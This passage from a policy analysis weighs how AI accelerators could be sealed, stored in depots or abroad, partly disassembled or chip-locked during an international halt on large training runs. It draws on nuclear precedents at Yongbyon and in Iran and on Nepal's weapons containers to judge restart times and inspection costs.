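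An equally long gap in inspections would be worse for chips, because in 18 months the example site could perform about 4,700 times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors who recounted the accelerators afterward would find none missing. The inspectorate should therefore receive meter and seal readings outside the country as they are taken, and should treat a government that withholds them as if it had broken the seals.

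### The test applied to accelerators

Who can respond depends on whether the owner or the host government breaks the arrangement. If an owner breaks the seals against the government's wishes, police can enter the building and the grid operator can disconnect it. If they have rehearsed this, the power might be off within an hour of the alarm. At sites with their own generators, someone would also have to cut off the fuel. If the host government breaks the arrangement, the police and the grid operator are on its side, and other governments are in the position they were in when North Korea broke the seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site in 2002.

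The table uses one hall of the example site, with 139 racks, because a cheater could gain something by restarting only some of the ten halls. The restart times of two to nine days assume the installation rates used earlier and a hall that is powered and ready.

| Where the racks are | Restart time for one hall | If the owner breaks the arrangement | If the host government does |
|---|---|---|---|
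| Sealed in place | Hours | Passes if the power can be cut at once | Fails |
| Depot in the same country | 2 to 9 days, plus loading and trucking | Passes if police stop the trucks | Fails unless other governments can act within days |
| Depot in a third country | None until that country releases the racks, then 2 to 9 days plus shipping | Passes | Passes for the owner's government, but the depot's host could seize the racks |

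Nuclear diplomacy took 62 days to reach the Security Council, seven times the longest installation time for one hall. At the fast rate, all of a site's accelerators could be reinstalled within 20 days. A domestic depot therefore gains very little against a government determined to break the arrangement, unless other countries have agreed on a response in advance and can carry it out within a few days.

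The test is a little too strict, because a response can still be useful after the machines restart, as long as it comes before the forbidden training run finishes. The computing time can therefore be added to the right-hand side. One hall would reach the draft treaty's limit in 28 hours, which adds little time. But a run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit, would take the whole site almost four months with H100s, and considerably less with newer chips. If governments mainly feared runs of that size, a response that took two months could still interrupt one, even at a site sealed in place. If they feared that a much smaller run could be dangerous, only custody that delays the restart would help.

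Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the response could be slow in the most important case, a violation by the United States or China. Those two countries would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which approves challenge inspections (visits to a place where someone suspects a violation) and needs consensus for proactive decisions. Read literally, these rules would let either country block an inspection of its own depot. To compensate, the draft supports each country's independent monitoring of the other and provides for "Protective Actions" against violators. These would have to be specific enough to start without a vote. For instance, governments could agree to automatically stop exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to a country if readings from its depot stop for 24 hours and inspectors cannot enter.

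In both nuclear cases, the breach followed a dispute over other parts of the agreement. North Korea began cutting seals 37 days after the consortium announced the end of oil deliveries, and Iran began to exceed its limits a year after the United States left the deal. An inspectorate could use the time after such a dispute begins to bring in extra inspectors, recount the racks and check that its alarms work. The inspectorate would be wise to do this routinely whenever a member threatens to leave, so that the recount does not look like an accusation.

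### Secret diversion and refilled halls

An owner who wants to keep using the accelerators for long would avoid restarting them openly. In a sealed hall, the power meter would show even one rack being switched on, so a careful owner would carry trays out and run them elsewhere. At a depot without high-capacity power, the owner's only option is to remove the hardware, all of which has to go through a few watched doors. If the depot is in a third country, the hardware would also have to clear customs.

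If the seals don't reveal a small diversion, monthly visits would usually detect it too late to pass the test. Chips the owner never declared are the easiest to divert, however, because no seal or visit covers them.

Moving the racks to a depot can give the owner somewhere to run those undeclared chips, because the hall keeps its transformers, pumps and pipes. An owner with 139 undeclared racks could install them there within two to nine days without breaking any of the depot's seals. A hall full of sealed racks would have no room for them. Iran refilled its halls this way, at least partly with machines that had never been in storage.

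New accelerators are much harder to make than centrifuges. Few companies can produce advanced chips, so an owner would have to hold some back before the halt, smuggle them or buy them from a factory that was still producing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to prevent such purchases. Companies could document every time components are moved or stored along the supply chain, and inspectors could monitor the factories and audit their inventories. Smuggling is already a serious problem. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chips smuggled into China alone would fill 66 halls of 10,000 chips each.

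The inspectorate should therefore keep its meters and cameras in an emptied hall. Almost any load is suspicious if the hall is supposed to stand empty. The meter is much less informative if the owner lets the hall to another company for ordinary computing, because a 16-megawatt load reads the same whether it comes from accelerators or other equipment. Capping the hall's power supply would help. At about 9 kilowatts a rack, the average in Twitter's old data center, a tenant with 139 ordinary racks needs only about 1.3 megawatts. That would run at most about ten GB300 racks, which would take more than two weeks to reach the limit. Removing the surplus transformers would enforce the cap better than a switch that the owner could turn back, but it would slow down the restart after the halt.

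A crisis in the first weeks of a halt could leave inspectors knowing little about data centers that had been declared but not yet inspected. The IAEA faced this problem at Isfahan, where Iran declared a new enrichment plant on June 12, 2025. The agency planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel complex at Isfahan that held enriched uranium, but the agency could not tell what the vehicles were doing.

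### Whether to concentrate the chips

Storing the chips in a few depots makes them easier to watch, and a convoy leaving one would be hard to miss. As Scher and colleagues point out, it also makes the chips easier to destroy in a crisis. A government has less reason to seize the chips if it knows its rival could destroy them.

Iran's case gives this argument some support. The strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, whose locations were public. But the strikes also ended the inspections, and afterward nobody outside Iran could establish what had survived. On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister told the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Those measures may have included moving them.

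Crated accelerators would be easier to move than an enrichment plant. Emptying a depot that held the racks from five example sites would take about 580 truckloads, so the host couldn't do it overnight, but 12 trucks could remove a hall's worth before an attack. Anyone who bombed the depot would then have to guess how many accelerators were inside. Planning to bomb depots also endangers the inspectors who provide the warning. Inspectors left Iran for their own safety, and Iran has since cited the threat of further attacks as its reason for keeping them away.

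The argument against storing every company's chips in a few depots is that the host government could seize them all in a single operation. With two depots, it would need only two groups of soldiers, and the chips would already be crated and listed in a register. A company could do little to resist, since its machines would no longer be in its own building.

Chips in bonded storage are harder to use after a seizure than chips sealed in place. A government that occupies ten sealed data centers can probably have them running within hours, because the computers are still installed and the staff know how to run them. If it occupies a depot, it gets crated chips and needs halls, power, cooling and crews before it can compute anything. Spreading the chips across ten data centers protects them very little from their own government, since police can reach all ten in a day almost as easily as two depots.

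Concentrating accelerators in depots is more dangerous if powered halls stand ready nearby, as they did at Natanz. It is also more dangerous if the likely threat is seizure by a small group, such as mutinous guards or a faction in a coup, that could hold one building but not ten. An agreement that uses depots should put them far from any large power supply and keep the emptied halls under inspection.

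### Storage in a third country

Scher and colleagues suggest storage in a third country. The 2015 deal with Iran is a partial precedent, because it applied this idea to nuclear material but not to machines. Iran had to send all its reactors' spent fuel abroad and eliminate 98 percent of its enriched uranium, but its surplus centrifuges stayed at Natanz.

Iran could not misuse the enriched uranium it had shipped out, but it could still make more. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated Iran's enriched stock at 9,875 kilograms, close to the roughly 10,000 kilograms it had before the deal, and part of the new stock was much closer to weapons grade. For a chip agreement, it would be safer to remove the accelerators themselves, because most countries could not build replacements as Iran could with its centrifuges.

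The host would be a country that neither the United States nor China controls, and it would run the depot under the same release rules as a domestic depot. If either country wanted its accelerators back early, it would have to persuade the host or use force against it, and both would be slow and hard to hide.

The host could seize the chips too, so the choice of country matters. A country with no large data centers would need about ten months to build a hall for them, judging by construction at Abilene, which leaves time for even slow diplomacy, but a country with spare halls could start running the chips within days. The host could also sell the chips or come under pressure from one of the rivals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shared export controls are hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break them, and a host's promise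 to guard another country's chips has the same weakness. Splitting each country's chips between two or three hosts would limit the damage.

Governments would still have strong reasons to refuse to store their chips abroad. A state that keeps its chips at home can restart them if the other side cheats, but once they are abroad it has to ask for them back. North Korea and Iran both justified their nuclear restarts by accusing the United States of breaking its side of the bargain, and a government that expects to be in that position would want its chips at home. China might fear American pressure on the host, and the United States might fear that foreign engineers would study its most advanced hardware. The country with more chips would also give up more by sending them abroad.

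If the return shipment took 30 days, the owner of the example site would also lose about $64 million, based on the value assumed earlier for a year's use. Ships would have to carry 1,900 tonnes of delicate equipment each way.

Some of these objections have partial answers. Both rivals could send their chips away on the same schedule, so that neither was exposed before the other. The agreement could also require the host to release one government's chips immediately if the other government seized its own. This would end the halt, but each government would gain less by breaking the halt and risk less by joining it.

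Sending only some of the chips abroad would be easier to accept, but it would give little protection against a government prepared to seize the rest. If the racks from nine of the example site's ten halls were overseas, the tenth hall could still reach the draft treaty's limit in 28 hours.

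## Combining seals, removed parts and shared locks

An inspectorate could seal the accelerators in their hall and put into storage only some of the parts they need to run. It could also fit the hall with a lock that neither side can open without the other knowing. Both ideas have been tried outside computing. North Korea stored parts of its nuclear plants after 2007, and Nepal's former rebels kept their rifles in locked containers watched by the United Nations.

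### Which parts to take

A GB300 rack has nine switch trays and eight power shelves, which convert the building's alternating current into direct current for the trays. Most cables from the racks to the cluster's own switches are optical fiber, and each end plugs into an optical module about the size of a pack of gum.

The table assumes that each accelerator has one network port and that the cluster network has three layers of 144-port switches. It also assumes that a pallet holds 16 power shelves, four switch trays or four cluster switches. For comparison, the complete racks would fill 116 trucks.

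| Part | Number at the example site | Truckloads | Sources of replacements | What could still run without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power shelves | 11,112 | 27 | Several manufacturers, or spare shelves in working racks | Nothing |
| Switch trays in the racks | 12,501 | About 120 | NVIDIA's suppliers, or other racks | Trays of four, joined more slowly through the cluster network |
| Cluster switches | About 3,500 | 34 | Several manufacturers, or other data centers | Each rack by itself |
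| Optical modules at the racks | 100,000 | 1 | Many manufacturers | Each rack by itself |

Only removing the power shelves stops everything, and crews would have to take all eight because four are enough to run the rack. An owner could also use spare shelves from working racks to power idle ones. If the owner may keep 139 racks running for permitted work, it could take three shelves from each, for a total of 417, enough to power 83 idle racks with five each.

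An owner who planned ahead could buy spare shelves. Refitting one hall would take 695, which two trucks could deliver. At an assumed price of $10,000 each, they would cost about $7 million, or 2 percent of the price of the hall's accelerators. Ten teams, each taking half an hour per rack, could install them in a working day.

Switch trays are much harder to buy because they fit only NVIDIA's racks, but taking the complete racks would be simpler than removing the trays. The trays are liquid-cooled, so crews would have to drain and cap each one, and the packed trays would fill slightly more trucks than the racks.

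Removing the cluster switches or optical modules leaves 1,389 working machines. Each would need about five months to perform the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, but all of them could still run existing models. They could also exchange some training data over the site's slower storage and maintenance networks. Storing network parts would therefore suit a milder agreement that bans large training runs but lets companies keep serving their users. Removing only the top layer of the cluster network, about 700 switches, would take less work, but it would leave groups of about 5,000 accelerators connected, and one group could reach the limit in a little over two days.

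Storing the power shelves is cheap and would delay a restart if the owner had not prepared for it. A government that would refuse to send its chips abroad might still agree to send its power shelves, since they hold no secrets. But a country that can run a large data center could probably manufacture replacements within weeks.

### The parts in storage at Yongbyon

North Korea shut down its Yongbyon plants again on July 15, 2007, four years after restarting them. This time, American technicians supervised as North Korean crews disabled the equipment. The American negotiator, Christopher Hill, wanted the plants stripped enough that a restart would take at least a year, according to World Nuclear News.

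Siegfried Hecker, a nuclear scientist at Stanford, inspected the work in February 2008. His report, printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea and Its Nuclear Program* (2008), lists 12 steps at three plants. At the fuel plant, crews removed and stored dissolver tanks, furnaces and eight lathes. At the reactor, they cut cooling pipes and removed the wooden interior of the cooling tower. At the reprocessing plant, they removed the machinery that brings spent fuel in and cuts it open, but left the rooms where plutonium is separated. Those rooms still held highly radioactive waste.

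By then, only two steps remained: unloading the reactor's 8,000 fuel rods and removing the control rod drives. North Korea deliberately slowed the unloading from 80 rods a day to 30, complaining that other governments were late with the fuel oil they had promised.

The stored machines stayed at Yongbyon under seal. The United States had wanted to ship them out of the country, but North Korea refused because it considered that dismantlement, according to Arms Control Wonk's *North Koreans Reverse Disablement, Kinda* (2008). North Korea offered to keep them anywhere on its territory, and the Americans chose Yongbyon because the equipment was too contaminated to take to a clean site.

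Because the machines were so close, North Korea could easily use them as a bargaining chip. In August 2008, it stopped disablement because the United States had not removed it from a list of state sponsors of terrorism. In September, it began taking equipment out of storage. It also made inspectors remove the seals and cameras from the reprocessing plant, as the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea ousts U.N. nuclear inspectors* reported. Disablement resumed after the United States took North Korea off the list in October.

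On April 14, 2009, North Korea told the inspectors that it was ending all cooperation. The inspectors removed their seals and switched off their cameras on April 15, then left on April 16, according to the IAEA (2009). The table compares what Hecker expected in 2008 with what happened afterward.

| What crews had disabled | Expected time to restore | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance to the reprocessing plant | Months | North Korea said it had finished reprocessing the 8,000 rods by the end of August 2009, within 20 weeks of the break |
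| Cooling tower | One year, according to the chief engineer; Hecker thought it could be much faster | North Korea blew up the tower in June 2008 and later used a pump house instead |
| All the plants | 6 to 12 months, or 12 to 18 if the unloading was finished and the fresh fuel made unusable or sold | The reactor was running or nearly running on August 31, 2013, 151 days after North Korea announced its restart |
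| Fuel rod workshop | About a year for the work needed to make new fuel | By November 2010, the building held 2,000 uranium centrifuges |

The reprocessing date comes from North Korea's own statement, reported in Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *N. Korea completes reprocessing of 8,000 spent fuel rods* (2009). The evidence for the reactor's restart is white steam in a satellite photograph, which 38 North's *North Korea Restarting Its 5 MW Reactor* (2013) interpreted as a sign that the reactor's generators were about to start.

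The five months for the reactor may understate the work involved, because North Korea could have made repairs during the four years without inspectors before it announced the restart. Hecker's *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010) had estimated that a restart would take about six months. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2013) describes trenches, dug near the reactor between March and June 2013, that appeared to be for a new cooling system. The agency had had no access since 2009 and could not determine when the reactor might start.

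The cooling tower is the most useful example for chip custody. Its demolition was televised, but North Korea did not need to rebuild it because it found another way to cool the reactor. A missing part delays a restart only until the quickest substitute is in place, and for a power shelf that could be a delivery from a warehouse. Storing parts at Yongbyon delayed a restart by months partly because the equipment was specialized and North Korea had few places to buy it, while data center owners have far more suppliers.

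### Nepal's locked containers

Nepal's government and Maoist rebels made peace in 2006, after a civil war that lasted more than ten years and killed around 15,000 people. The Maoist fighters moved into seven main camps and 21 smaller ones. The peace agreement did not require them to surrender their weapons, but the governing parties would not admit the Maoists to an interim government without progress on controlling arms (United Nations, 2007).

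The *Agreement on the Monitoring of Arms and Armies* (2006), in the Peace Agreements Database, sets out the compromise. Maoist fighters put their weapons in shipping containers at the main camps, with a list of serial numbers. The United Nations supplied a single lock for each container, and the Maoist camp commander kept the key. UN staff watched the containers through cameras from an office in the camp, and a device on each door recorded every opening. Opening a door without first switching off the alarm for an inspection would set off sirens in both the UN office and the commander's. The Nepal Army had to store an equal number of weapons under the same terms and kept its own key.

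Nepal's Maoists registered 3,475 weapons and stored 2,855 of them, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Disarmament*. The other 620 were for guarding the camps and the party's leaders. The Nepalese army also stored 2,855 weapons, in Kathmandu, where UN teams put a barcode on each one and filled 14 containers (UN News' *UN starts registering Nepalese army weapons under latest phase of peace deal*).

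Monitoring started before most of the equipment was ready. Martin (2007), in *Statement of Ian Martin, Special Representative of the United Nations Secretary-General*, reported in February that only one of the seven main camps had its cameras and alarms. At every camp, monitors lived close to the containers and watched them around the clock. A chip inspectorate could likewise post people at data centers until the cameras arrive.

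Ian Martin could not say whether the Maoists had declared all their weapons. The UN also did not observe who went in and out of the camps, as he explained in *Ian Martin: Too Many Challenges Ahead for Nepal* (2008). The UN mission, UNMIN, had no power to enforce anything, according to the United Nations Information Centre's *Press Statement On UNMIN's Arms Monitoring Mandate* (2009).

The mission's mandate ended in January 2011, before the parties had decided the fighters' future. Its head, Karin Landgren, warned that its departure seemed likely to create "a legal void", according to the United Nations. The parties agreed on further monitoring only "at the last hour", she said in UN News' *Nepal* (2011), and a committee of Nepali politicians took over. The Maoists at first refused to give up the keys that year. In September they handed them over at six camps, but commanders at the seventh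 said they had no orders from the party (myRepublica's *Keys handed over in six cantonments*).

The army took control of the camps and containers in April 2012. The containers then held more than 3,000 weapons, according to The Hindu. That is at least as many as the Maoists had stored five years earlier, so the arrangement seems to have worked, even after the UN left. An agreement on chips should still name a successor to the inspectorate in advance, with the right to use its keys and cameras.

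In Nepal, the Maoists kept the key to the containers that held their weapons. They could open a container, but the lock made any opening obvious, and if they took their weapons back, the army could take back its own. This made the arrangement easier to accept than handing the weapons over. Two rival governments could copy it by sealing equal amounts of computing capacity in place. Each would keep its own keys, and opening a seal would set off alarms in both capitals.

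Whether the threat of a matching restart would deter a breach depends on why the governments agreed to halt. It is a good deterrent if each mainly fears falling behind the other. If they fear what a new AI model might do, a second country restarting its data centers would only add to the danger.

A lock that needs both sides' keys would be stricter. Electricians use hasps that hold several padlocks, so nobody can turn on a circuit until every worker has removed their own. At the example site, the owner, the inspectorate and a rival government could each padlock the 140 main and backup switches that feed the racks. Someone with bolt cutters could remove the padlocks in minutes, but nobody could restart a hall by mistake or plausibly claim to have had permission.

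### Locks inside the chips

A lock in the chip itself would be much harder to cut off. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each accelerator. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and needs regular permission to perform it.

When the chip is switched on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number and sends it out through the chip's owner. Whoever controls the halt signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a license. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working. An old license can't be reused because the next random number will be different.

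If a chip has thousands of locking blocks instead of a single lock, an attacker has to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Several governments could share control of the signing keys, much as in Buterin's three-signature scheme. The keys would need backups, because losing them all would disable the chips permanently.

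Such a lock would remove much of the case for depots. An owner or host government that seized a sealed data center would still need licenses to run the accelerators, so the racks could stay in place with their cables connected. Stolen accelerators would be worth only what a buyer hoped to get from them after the halt. When the halt ended, the authorities could release a million accelerators by sending out licenses, without moving any hardware. During the halt, they could also allow small amounts of computing, enough for technicians to test a rack but not to train a large model.

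Some physical custody would still be sensible. Petrie mainly aims to stop a well-funded group, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He treats an attack by a government as a more ambitious case. A two-year halt would give a government plenty of time to study the chips in a laboratory, but seals and counts would at least show whether any chips had been taken to one.

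The design has not been built, and it cannot be added to finished chips. In *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build security hardware into all leading accelerators. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for the most advanced AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They add that the process would take longer if the stock of chips grew more slowly. A halt that stopped production would therefore also stop chips without locks from being replaced.

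Petrie and Aarne describe weaker measures that could be applied to installed chips sooner. Technicians could replace a server's network card with one that checks what the accelerators are doing, but an attacker could more easily separate the card from the chip. New firmware might make existing accelerators periodically ask for permission, though a physical attack could defeat it. Neither measure would help much in a sudden halt unless it was in place before the shutdown. The chip fingerprints and timing tests published in 2026 can help identify an accelerator but cannot stop it from running.

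### A rule for sorting sites

For accelerators without locks, an inspectorate needs some way of deciding which sites to seal and which to empty. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes mainly by size and leaves medium-sized clusters without a rule. A fuller rule could send the accelerators to a depot if any of these is true, and otherwise seal them in place:

1. The authorities could not cut the power before the site restarted and performed 10²⁴ operations.
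2. The owner cannot keep the room closed to everyone else for the whole halt.
3. The halt is likely to last longer than the break-even length, beyond which a depot needs less inspection.

Size matters most to the first condition. *N* accelerators, each counted as one H100, need about 11,680/*N* days to perform 10²⁴ operations.

| | Example site | Rented hall | University cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
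| Accelerators | 100,000 | 2,000 | 64 |
| Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | About 3 hours | About 6 days | About 6 months |
| Control of the room | Owner | Landlord and tenant | Shared with other departments |
| Field inspection a month if sealed | 14 inspector-days | 5 | 4.5 |
| The same per 1,000 accelerators | 0.14 | 2.5 | 70 |
| Break-even length | 30 months | About 2 months | Less than 1 month |
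| Two-year halt | Seal | Depot | Depot |

The inspection figures are based on one visit a month and exclude the review of camera images. Most of the effort at the two smaller sites is travel.

The example site meets none of the conditions for removal if police and the grid operator can cut its power within an hour or so. Its break-even length, taken from the comparison of ten such sites with two depots, is longer than two years. The inspectorate could add padlocks on the switches and perhaps store the power shelves. But if a rival government insisted on inspectors in the building at all times, the break-even length would fall to about two months, and the racks would go to a depot under the rule. If the host government, which controls the police, is the likely cheat, the first condition also favours removal. But a depot in the same country would gain only days, so the choice would be between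 sealing the racks in place and moving them to a third country.

The **rented hall** is small enough that six days is plenty of time to cut the power, but the landlord has keys, other tenants may share the electricity meter, and the lease could end during the halt, as Carpathia's did while it was storing Megaupload's servers. Moving the hall's 28 racks to a depot would take three truckloads and about ten extra inspector-days, including a second trip. It would then save almost five inspector-days a month, so the depot would need less total inspection than sealing if the halt lasted more than about two months. For a halt of six weeks, sealing would be reasonable if the landlord agreed in writing to keep everyone out.

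If someone restarted the **university cluster**, somebody would notice before it could train a large model. Theft is the greater risk. If the 64 accelerators are in eight servers of eight, the servers are the kind that smugglers' customers prefer, and students and technicians go in and out of the room. One van could move all eight servers to storage in a day. In many such servers the accelerators share one removable board, so a technician might be able to take only the boards and leave the rest with the university. Storing parts works well here because the boards are hard to replace.

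Faster chips would shorten these times. If each accelerator did the work of five H100s, the rented hall would reach the limit in a little over a day and the university cluster in about five weeks. Police could still get to either in time, but the inspectorate should calculate each site's figure from the chips in its racks. It should also add up all the accelerators an owner has in one city, because an owner who preferred one form of custody could split a large cluster between several halls to get it.
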